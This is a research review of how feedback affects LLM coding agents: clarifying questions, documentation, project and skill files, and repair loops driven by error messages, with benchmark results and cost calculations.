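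Repeating the details helps somewhat. When the simulated user restated everything in one last message, GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the details as a bulleted list in a fresh conversation. Both versions end with the full list of details, so the earlier conversation itself probably lowered the score. This controlled comparison, which Piccolo and colleagues' observations about restarts lacked, favors starting again with everything learned so far.

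*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the details arrived in random order, which can produce nonsense such as changing a variable before defining it. However, Laban and colleagues told the simulated user to pick whichever detail fit the conversation best, which should have avoided the worst cases. They also split the instructions more finely than most real conversations do, but in a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got lost even when the instruction came in two pieces.

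Newer models still lose points on the benchmark. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran it with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Averaged over the six kinds of task, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna.

They also replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it regenerate the final answer. This raised scores by 2.7 points overall but lowered them by 13.3 points on code, probably because earlier drafts contain work worth keeping. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that dropping old replies recovered part of the lost performance on math problems, so whether removing replies helps seems to depend on the task.

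Adding a requirement late can also break code that already worked, which may then need another correction. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations that kept adding requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behavior that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input.

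### Agents that ask before they code

An agent could avoid some late corrections by asking questions first. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. An LLM shortened each one, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents worked from the full text, the short version, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full text and would answer questions.

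When the instructions required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its score on the full reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Without that requirement, the agents almost never asked.

In a second experiment, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could decide whether to ask questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 95% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it.

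The questions also differed in quality. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first, then asked about four questions per report, mostly about what the program should do. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked about six questions and obtained about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know.

These agents are now old, and the gaps in the reports were artificial. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 100 larger software projects, each based on a real commission worth at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agent could question a simulated client for an unlimited time, then built the software without further contact. A project counted as solved only if it passed every acceptance test.

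GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models and solved 67% of the projects. The researchers varied the access to information for two weaker models.

| Access to the client's requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

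The first row makes the agents look worse than they would to a client, because the tests call the software in a particular way and an agent that can't ask questions may build something sensible that the tests can't run. The gap between agents that can ask questions and agents given complete requirements is more informative, since an agent that can ask could have asked how to deliver the work. After asking questions, Luna met 83% of the individual requirements, but with about five requirements per project, it met all of them only half the time.

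The main problem was that the agents stopped asking questions too early. Although they could ask unlimited questions, they had fully learned only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when they began to code. Misunderstanding was rarer, with agents later misexplaining 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had stated in full.

Agents did worse when they could also ask questions during coding, which seems odd because they could still have asked everything at the start. The researchers suggest that new answers kept overturning earlier assumptions and that the agents confused old requirements with new ones. This fits what Laban and colleagues saw in conversations.

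Questions at the start can't uncover every requirement, however. In the real conversations behind these projects, about 69% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, and a developer working with an agent would probably have to supply many of them as corrections.

### What a question costs

Suppose that answering a question takes the user q minutes, that a later correction takes c minutes, and that the model's best guess is wrong with probability p. Asking saves time when

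p × c > q

If a question takes one minute and a correction takes ten, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of guessing wrong. If that chance is 20% for each of the five open points above, asking about all of them takes 5 minutes, while corrections would take 10 minutes on average. If the chance were 5%, corrections would average only 2.5 minutes, and the questions would waste the user's time.

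The minutes are invented, and experiments with simulated users don't supply real ones, because no person spends time answering. They do show how late answers affect the agent's success. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 18 code-repair tasks and restored it at a fixed point in the agent's work. When the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeded was 86% if the information came a tenth of the way through, 71% if it came nine tenths of the way through, and 46% if it never came. For missing rules or limits, the figures were 81%, 68% and 56%.

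A late correction was much better than none on code repair, but it took more work. The number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the missing information came later. The samples are small, and in a set of short tool-use tasks, information about which data to use did more harm than good when it came near the end.

The same researchers let three models decide when to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

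Asking more questions helps little if the answers wouldn't change what the program does. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates programs under the alternative answers to each candidate question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. In the booking example, asking whether to count nights or calendar days would pass this filter because the programs return 2 and 3, but asking whether to use a loop would not. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, also looks for differences in program behavior, but according to *CONTRA* it asks many unnecessary questions. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the newer method best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested.

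Clarifying questions may also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read LLM-written answers, some of which contained errors. Participants reported 30% of the errors when the LLM had asked clarifying questions first and 38% when it had not. Afterwards, they said they had noticed 40% and 50%, respectively. The study used prose rather than code, but if developers react the same way, an agent that asks questions will receive fewer corrections partly because its users miss more of its mistakes.

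## Reference materials and algorithm descriptions

Developers also step in when the request is complete but the model lacks knowledge that anyone could look up, such as how a library works or the steps of an algorithm. They can paste in documentation, point to a paper, show a worked example or write out the steps.

If a program failed because the model didn't know the method, the model needs a description of it, but a description won't help the model find a coding mistake in a method it already knows.

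### Not knowing a method and failing to implement it

In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) asked six LLMs for Python functions that plan a path around rectangular obstacles. The prompt listed eight requirements and named the algorithm but did not describe it. If a program was unusable, the researchers sent the same prompt again, for up to five attempts in total.

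The models did well with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. When the prompt asked for the shortest path, five of the six programs found it on all three test maps. When the prompt asked only for "a path", DeepSeek's program tried to find the shortest one but counted a diagonal step as the same length as a horizontal one, although it is √2 times as long. DeepSeek could evidently write the algorithm. A textbook description wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Dijkstra's algorithm uses whatever step lengths the program gives it.

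No model implemented the Voronoi method, which keeps the path as far as possible from the obstacles. It draws lines midway between neighboring obstacles and searches for a route along them. The models relied on a function in the SciPy library that accepts only points, but the obstacles were rectangles. A working program would need to place points along the obstacles' edges, call the function, and delete the lines that run inside obstacles. Five models instead used Dijkstra's algorithm or a close relative, A\*, and the sixth produced nonsense. These algorithms found paths, so a test that checked only for a valid path could have accepted them.

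Adding two or three sentences to explain the missing steps might have been enough, but the researchers didn't try this. They found far more Python code online for Dijkstra's algorithm (1,242 search results) than for the Voronoi method (142), which is consistent with a lack of knowledge about the Voronoi method. With only three algorithms, though, it is hard to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

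### Research code with five levels of feedback

The RECODE-H benchmark, by Miao and colleagues, systematically varies the amount of explanation. Its 102 tasks come from papers published since 2023 whose researchers released working code. The model starts with the paper's description of the method, the surrounding code, and an instruction that gives the function's name, purpose, inputs and outputs. Tests then run the model's code and the reference code on the same inputs and compare the results.

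The model has ten rounds. After each failure it receives feedback at one of five levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- Level 0: the code failed, and here is the log.
- Level 1: a short description of the error.
- Level 2: an explanation of its cause.
- Level 3: instructions in words for fixing it.
- Level 4: the correct code.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within ten rounds. The last row is the plain average of the seven models.

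| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.9 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8 | 26.5 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 47.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 58.8 |
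| Average | 14.6 | 27.0 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 58.5 |

On average, describing the error added about 12 points, explaining its cause 11, describing the fix 5, and supplying the code 15. Once a model knew the error and its cause, it usually either could work out the fix itself or couldn't use the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved no more tasks at Level 3 than at Level 2. The share of feedback Claude acted on also fell as the feedback became more detailed, from 82% at Level 1 to 68% at Level 3.

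The main lesson for developers is that explaining in words what is wrong with the code helps more than describing in words how to fix it. Miao and colleagues emphasize the gain from Level 0 to Level 1, but for four of the seven models, the largest gain came from the step to actual code.

More detailed feedback didn't reduce the number of turns DeepSeek-V3.1 took on the tasks it solved. Its first correct program typically came at turn 2.1 at Level 0 (Recall divided by MRR), and at turns 3.0, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 at the next four levels. Better feedback let the model solve harder tasks, which take more turns, and this probably hides any turns saved on the easier ones.

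The corresponding figure of about 6 turns for GPT-5 at Level 4 is doubtful. Miao and colleagues also break the results down by the year of the paper, with solve rates that match those at Level 4. In that breakdown, GPT-5's mean reciprocal rank, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 22%, against 11.9% in the main results. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the two figures agree to within a percentage point. If the breakdown is right, GPT-5 typically needed about 3.2 turns, and the apparent gap between the two models comes from an error in the main results.

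### What the models lacked

GPT-5 also sorted the errors by cause, and people who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 98 of them. Among GPT-5's own errors, 50% came from missing knowledge or context, such as an unfamiliar term or an unstated assumption. Another 34% came from misreading the paper or the instruction, 11% were syntax errors, crashes and basic logic mistakes, and 4% came from a poor fit with the rest of the project.

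After feedback, GPT-5 fully fixed 66% of the errors caused by missing knowledge, compared with 52% of those caused by misreading the paper. The model already had the paper when it misread it, so more explanation of the same kind may not have helped much. The categories overlap somewhat, since an unstated assumption is arguably a missing requirement.

### Why tasks fail even when the code is supplied

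GPT-5 failed 28% of the tasks at Level 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed 29%, although this level should be close to a copying exercise. This is partly because the feedback often didn't contain the reference code. An LLM, o4-mini, wrote all the feedback and had the reference code, explanatory comments and test results. In a sample of its Level 4 messages, only 19.5% contained snippets of the reference code. Some of the others may have contained equivalent code with different variable names, which a search for matching text could miss.

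Models also failed to use some of the feedback they received. At Level 4, GPT-5 ignored 8% of the feedback and acted on another 21% without fixing the error, while Claude Sonnet 4 ignored 22%. Even correct code has to match the project's names and data formats and work with its other functions.

Some differences from the reference code are very small. In one published example, the task was min-p sampling, in which an LLM chooses its next word only from words that are likely enough compared with the most likely one. The reference program also keeps a minimum number of words however unlikely they are, a rule that the quoted passage from the paper doesn't mention. The model's program implemented this rule differently. According to o4-mini, it could keep different words when several were equally likely, which would explain a failed test. The feedback ended with four lines of code to paste in.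 A developer who didn't care which of the equally likely words were kept might have accepted the first version.

With 15 rounds instead of ten, GPT-5 solved 54.9%, 77.9%, 88.0%, 96.3% and 97.2% of tasks at Levels 0 to 4. These figures suggest that instructions in words are almost as good as code if the developer is willing to keep going, but the comparison with ten rounds is shaky. GPT-5 solved only 64% of the Level 3 tasks in the first ten rounds, so it would have had to solve 90% of the rest in the next five. Four of the five percentages also don't match any whole number of tasks out of 102. For example, 96.3% falls between 98 tasks (96.1%) and 99 tasks (97.1%). The longer runs may have used a different set of tasks or averaged several runs.

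The helper could consult a correct solution, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so the results probably overstate what a developer could achieve. In a small test with 50 samples of human feedback, GPT-5 improved less at every level than it did with o4-mini's feedback. The people tended to point out surface problems without giving the cause.

### Hints for olympiad problems

An older experiment more clearly separates knowing the method from being able to use it. For *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them on the first attempt.

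The researchers then picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had solved with any automatic method. Thirteen came from the easiest of the contest's four tiers. A person who had the solutions pointed out mistakes and gave general hints, but couldn't dictate specific fixes. The model had three attempts per problem, each with up to five versions of the code and one run against the tests. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none.

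Some hints only ruled out an approach. For example, GPT-4 found the right strategy itself after being told not to use a certain data structure. Other hints came close to giving away the idea. In one problem, GPT-4 was simulating a process step by step, and the person asked whether it could use the order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly. GPT-4 could write the program once it had the idea. GPT-3.5 responded to hints with irrelevant changes, so it had problems beyond the missing idea.

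Like the 2021 hint experiment, this one had no comparison group that was told only that the program was wrong. GPT-4 sometimes recovered after being told that its approach was wrong, so the content of the hints may explain only part of their benefit.

Shi and colleagues also tested reference materials without human help. Adding a relevant textbook chapter to the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 8.7% to 10.3%. Adding similar problems with their solutions raised it to 14.3%, and combining the solved problems with repair based on the sample tests raised it to 20.2%. Scores dropped significantly when the researchers removed key parts of the solved problems, so the model was using their content.

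Models no longer need hints on problems of this kind. At the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*).

### Library documentation

An LLM can't deduce the function names in a library it doesn't know, so documentation should help most with unfamiliar libraries. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) tested this on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Four LLMs had to fill in a missing line of code, given the lines before it and the expected output. Automatically retrieving documentation and adding it to the prompt improved their results by 83% to 220%.

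Code examples accounted for most of the gain. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarizes a study in which accuracy fell from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39 when the researchers deleted the examples but kept the descriptions and parameter lists.

That drop exaggerates the value of examples in ordinary use. The researchers built each task from an example in the documentation, and in the main experiments they left that example in, so a model that found the right page could often copy the answer. They did this to measure the most that documentation could achieve. They also tested examples that didn't match the task, and warn that an example that doesn't cover the intended use can mislead the model.

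Models have more trouble following documentation when they learned an older version of the library in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 functions that had been changed, added or replaced since the models were trained. For example, SciPy has dropped its `histogram` function, and programmers should call NumPy's version instead. Given only a note describing the change, 11 models took it up in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%.

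The remaining failures included wrong parameters and functions that don't exist. Asking a model to check its code against the documentation and revise it raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, are now old, and the test didn't let them run their code and see the errors. A current agent would catch many of these mistakes without a developer.

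### Standing instructions for a project

Developers can also put what an agent should know in a file that it loads at the start of every session. Many projects have one called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes the project's layout, its coding conventions and how to run the tests.

These files have done little to improve correctness. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, averaging 641 words. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. LLM-written files lowered it by 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from better-known projects, and raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%.

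The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant code sooner, probably because they could search for it themselves. An LLM had also rewritten each task description to be detailed and precise, which left less for a project file to add.

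In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment to look at why the files don't help, testing Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved the task in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved it in 59% and 57%. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

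Khatri then read the runs that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built a whole optimization step but introduced a bug. In another, it retried after a failure instead of renewing a login token before it expired. Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of implementation skill rather than missing knowledge. That seems right for the bug, but one sentence in the request might have prevented the login problem, and a general project file is unlikely to contain that sentence.

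The files may still save time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), median running time fell by 29% and median output by 17%, the opposite of Gloaguen and colleagues' result on cost. A saving may be more likely when the file warns of a slow step. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The result covers only five tasks, but without the warning an agent would have had to learn that the suite was slow by waiting for it.

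### Skill files for particular tasks

Skill files contain instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task, and an agent loads them when needed. They have produced much larger gains than project files. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks in various fields, skill files prepared by people raised the success rates of three recent agents by 18 to 25 points.

When the same agents wrote their own skill files before starting, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. A model can't write down a method it doesn't know, and a plausible but wrong procedure is worse than none. The amount of text matters too. *SoK* (2026) summarizes earlier results from the same benchmark, in which two or three focused modules added 18.6 points, while four or more added only 5.9.

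The most useful parts of reference material seem to be those containing knowledge the model couldn't have produced itself. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found that models rewriting skill files tended to remove such knowledge. Marking it in the original files, without changing their wording, raised success by 4.8 points on average and helped all six agents tested.

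People may not have to write these files if the agent can test them. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that revises a skill file, runs the agent with it, and keeps a fix only if the run makes progress on the earlier failure. With these files, the agent reached a 60.7% success rate on the benchmark, higher than with files people had prepared. So an agent can gather missing knowledge by trial and error, but someone still has to supply a way to judge the result.

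### What a precise description costs

A description can be short when the model can fill in the rest. "Use Dijkstra's algorithm" was enough for most models because they knew the steps, but "use the Voronoi algorithm" was not. To guarantee the right program, a description would have to specify the output for every valid input, including what to do when two words are equally likely. Such a description is nearly a program, and writing it takes similar skill. The olympiad problems averaged 453 words, and the official explanations of their solutions averaged 1,108.

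Suppose that writing the program by hand takes W minutes, and that the developer does so whenever the model fails. If explanations raise the model's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, they save time only if the average time spent on them per task, d, satisfies

d < (p₁ − p₀) × W

In RECODE-H, raising feedback from Level 0 to Level 3 increased GPT-5's chance of solving a task from 29.4% to 63.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 10.8% to 49.0%. Explanations would therefore save time only if they took less than 34% (GPT-5) or 38% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of the time needed to write the code, counting all ten rounds and the tasks that still fail. Level 4 feedback can't save time on a single task because the developer must already have the code to supply it.

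This calculation leaves out the time spent reading the model's code, so it overstates the benefit of explanations. It also leaves out reuse, which can justify much more writing. A skill file that takes eight hours to write adds about five minutes of writing time per task if it is used for 100 tasks.

Even a good description leaves work for the developer. The path-planning researchers compare writing prompts to writing a requirements document, and list testing, debugging, tuning, speeding up the code and improving its style as further human work. Their third algorithm, the rapidly-exploring random tree, grows a tree of random points until it reaches the goal. On the hardest map, GPT-4o's program succeeded in 16% of runs and Grok 3's in 100%, partly because Grok 3's allowed five times as many steps. DeepSeek added a data structure meant to speed up the search, but its program had to rebuild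 it at every step, which made the search slower than a simple one.

The prompt didn't cover these choices. The developer would have had to know the algorithm well enough to ask for more steps or to notice the slow search. A current agent that runs its own code could find both problems, but the user still has to decide how much running time to trade for a higher success rate.

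## Running the code and returning the errors

In RECODE-H, models solved the fewest tasks with the test log, the only feedback that no person would have to write. The tasks came from research papers and often needed knowledge that is rarely in a log. On ordinary programming tasks, error messages can replace more of the developer's work.

### One program, three errors

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function `last_gap(dates)` that returns the number of days between the two latest dates in a list. As an example, the developer says that `["2026-03-01", "2026-01-10", "2026-02-27"]` should return 2. A script runs each version the model writes on this example and sends the model any error or wrong result.

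| Version | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the texts and subtracts the last two | Type error: Python can't subtract text from text |
| 2 | Converts the texts with `date.fromisoformat` first | Name error: `date` is not defined |
| 3 | Adds `from datetime import date` | Returns `timedelta(days=2)`, expected 2 |
| 4 | Adds `.days` to the result | Returns 2, so the loop stops |

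The model needed three repair rounds, and the developer wrote nothing. Python stops at the first line that crashes, so each error appeared only after the previous one was fixed. The number of rounds therefore depends on how many layers of errors a program has, as well as how hard they are to fix.

Studies differ in what they put in the next prompt. When a program crashes or doesn't compile, *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) passes on the message from Python or the compiler. When the program prints the wrong output, *PROBE* reports only that the code failed the tests. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) also gives the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In the example, a message that only reports the failure would leave the model to guess what was wrong with version 3, while the input and outputs would show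 it.

Studies also differ in how much history they send the model. Zhang and Kothari send the whole conversation each time, including every earlier version of the program, whereas Arimbur's formula includes only the latest program and its error. Most experiments stop after two to ten rounds. Zhang and Kothari chose ten rounds after a trial on ten problems, in which the success rate stopped rising after the eighth round.

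### Errors that repair removes

An early experiment showed that removing an error doesn't always produce a correct program. In *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 728 problems from the practice site LeetCode in five programming languages. They sent failed programs back with the site's error messages for up to five rounds. In the table, "error removed" means that the final program no longer had that error and didn't fail to compile or crash in some other way.

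| First result | Programs sent back | Error removed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 155 | 74% | 26% |
| Crashed | 184 | 78% | 28% |
| Too slow | 140 | 77% | 31% |
| Wrong output | 157 | – | 16% |

About half of the programs that initially didn't compile ended up running but gave the wrong output or took too long. Counting repaired compiler errors would have made the loop look almost three times as useful as it was.

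Two graduate students sorted the 157 programs with wrong output by type of error. In 62, the whole algorithm was unsuitable for the problem, and ChatGPT repaired one of these. Smaller logic errors could also persist. One program stored a box's category as "Bulky", "Heavy" or "Neither" and then checked whether the category equaled "Bulky" and "Heavy" at the same time, which can never be true. A person would spot this quickly, but the error message showed only that the program had printed "Bulky" instead of "Both".

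Twenty-one of the 25 successful repairs of wrong output took a single round. Liu and colleagues gave ten of the remaining programs ten rounds each, and two more became correct.

Even a precise error message didn't always help. In one C program, ChatGPT put a label directly before a declaration, which C didn't allow. It mentioned the problem in every reply, but the code still contained it after five rounds.

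Newer models make better use of the same kind of feedback. Zhang and Kothari tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the 32 LeetCode problems the models had failed most often, in Python and Java, with up to ten attempts. The table adds up their counts across models and languages.

| Error | Occurrences | Next version passed more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 17 | 88% |
| Crashed | 46 | 61% |
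| Wrong output | 1,184 | 34% |
| Too slow | 230 | 20% |
| Out of memory | 12 | 33% |

The last column is a generous measure because it counts a version that passes one more test as a repair, even if the version is still wrong. Wrong output and slowness made up 95% of the errors, so the errors the loop handles best were the rarest.

The average for wrong output combines two very different rates. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved their program after 56% of wrong outputs, compared with 27% for the other two. They also kept improving over several rounds, while the others usually stopped after one or two.

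The loop worked especially well in one published case. GPT-o4-mini's first program for a cost-minimizing problem passed 98.3% of the tests and failed the rest because it checked too few candidate answers. Given two failing examples, the model revised the program to check more candidates, and the third version passed every test.

In another case, DeepSeek-R1's programs exceeded the time limit in all ten attempts at a problem about paths in a tree. The sixth version replaced one slow loop with another that did the same amount of work. The feedback after each attempt told the model only that its program had exceeded the time limit and should use a faster algorithm, without identifying which part of the code was slow.

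DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems on its first attempt and up to 69% within ten attempts. Some of this gain would probably have come without feedback, because the researchers chose problems on which earlier attempts had failed, and a model that fails once may succeed on a second try. The study did not compare these results with fresh attempts made without feedback.

How much compiler messages can help also depends on the programming language. Nogueira and colleagues found that failed Python programs mostly gave wrong output or ran too long, while failed Rust programs often didn't compile. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about how programs use memory, so it catches some mistakes at compile time that other languages would let through.

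### Five rounds in ABAP

Models are less proficient in ABAP than in Python because companies rarely publish their ABAP code, which makes ABAP a good language for testing how much error messages help a model. The SAP system used by Wallraven and colleagues creates the program, checks its syntax and runs the tests, stopping at the first stage that fails. The model receives the message from that stage, so the feedback includes test results as well as compiler errors. The table gives the cumulative percentage of runs solved.

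| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 63.2 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 13.6 | 26.3 | 35.3 | 41.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 20.9 |

One passage of the study gives GPT-5's success after two rounds as 53%, but that is Claude Sonnet 4's figure.

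A higher initial success rate did not guarantee more improvement from feedback. Qwen3-Coder's success rate started at 11.7% and hardly improved, while Llama solved nothing until the second round and then caught up with Qwen3-Coder. About 85% of GPT-5's errors were syntax errors, which would explain its large gains, since the SAP system identified mistakes in a language GPT-5 could already partly write.

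The gains shrink partly because fewer tasks remain. The fix rate, which counts only the tasks still failing at the start of each round, removes this effect.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 29% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 19% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

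GPT-5's repair rate was as high in the second round as in the first, then fell by more than half. Claude's rate fell more slowly, from 23% to 16%. A fixed rule such as "stop after two rounds" would have suited Qwen3-Coder, but GPT-5 would have missed almost a fifth of all tasks, which it solved in later rounds.

The tasks still unsolved after five rounds were mostly ones that the models could not do. By then, GPT-5 and Claude had solved nearly every task in either all ten runs or at most one. There were 20 tasks that no model ever solved, all adapted from HumanEval, whose short problems are easy for current models in Python. Nineteen of the 20 involved lists, which models may struggle with in ABAP, but a mismatch between the task descriptions and the tests could also be the cause.

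### Repair or start again

After a failure, a model can repair the program or ignore it and write a new one. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt solves the task, and r the chance that a repair does. If there is time for only one more program, repair is the better choice only if

r > p

After a failure, repairing the program is better than writing a new one if the chance that a repair works, r, is higher than the chance that a new program works, p. A model that repairs 20% of its failures should therefore start again if it solves the task 30% of the time, but repair if it solves the task 5% of the time. The same rule applies to larger budgets if all attempts are independent. The chance that everything fails is [(1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ with n programs and one repair of each, and (1 − p)²ⁿ with 2n new programs. The second is larger exactly when r > p.

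In this rule, p has to be the success rate on the tasks that failed. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its overall first-try rate is 50%, but nine out of ten failures come from the hard half, so a fresh attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Repair therefore has to beat 18%, and anyone comparing it with 50% would give up on it too early.

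A repair can also use more tokens than a fresh attempt, because the prompt contains the old code and the error, and the model may write an explanation before the new program. If one repair uses as many tokens as two fresh attempts, its chance of success has to be higher than the chance that at least one of the two works. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the chance that a single fresh attempt works, so it is 36% for p = 20%.

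The ABAP study didn't compare repair with fresh attempts, but its results give an upper limit on what fresh attempts could have achieved. If every task were equally hard, six independent attempts would solve a share of 1 − (1 − p)⁶, where p is the overall first-try success rate. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can only lower this share, because extra attempts don't help on tasks that the model always or never solves. For GPT-5, the limit is 72%, and repair reached 77% with the same number of programs. For GPT-OSS-120B, the limit is 8%, and repair reached 46%.

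Claude Sonnet 4 reached 75%, below its limit of 81%, so it is unclear from these numbers which method was better. Qwen3-Coder reached 21%, far below its limit of 53%, and might have done better by starting again each time.

### The repair tree

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods directly. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS. For each problem, a model first wrote several independent programs. If none passed the tests, the model wrote one or more repairs of each program, briefly explaining what had gone wrong before writing each repair. The researchers call the result a repair tree because each program branches into explanations and repairs.

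A tree with n starting programs and m repairs of each contains n + n × m programs. The researchers compared its success with that of the same number of fresh programs. To test many tree shapes without generating each tree from scratch, they built one very large tree per problem and randomly drew 1,000 smaller trees of each shape from it.

The gains from repair were modest. On APPS, GPT-4 solved at most 8% more problems with repair than with fresh programs. This is a relative gain, so a model that solved 50% of the problems with fresh programs would solve 54% with repair. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS as a whole, but up to 34% on the hardest problems. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10%, and GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly everything, gained up to 3%.

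How the repairs were spread across starting programs mattered more than how many there were. With ten starting programs and one repair of each, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many APPS problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two starting programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as it did with 22 fresh programs.

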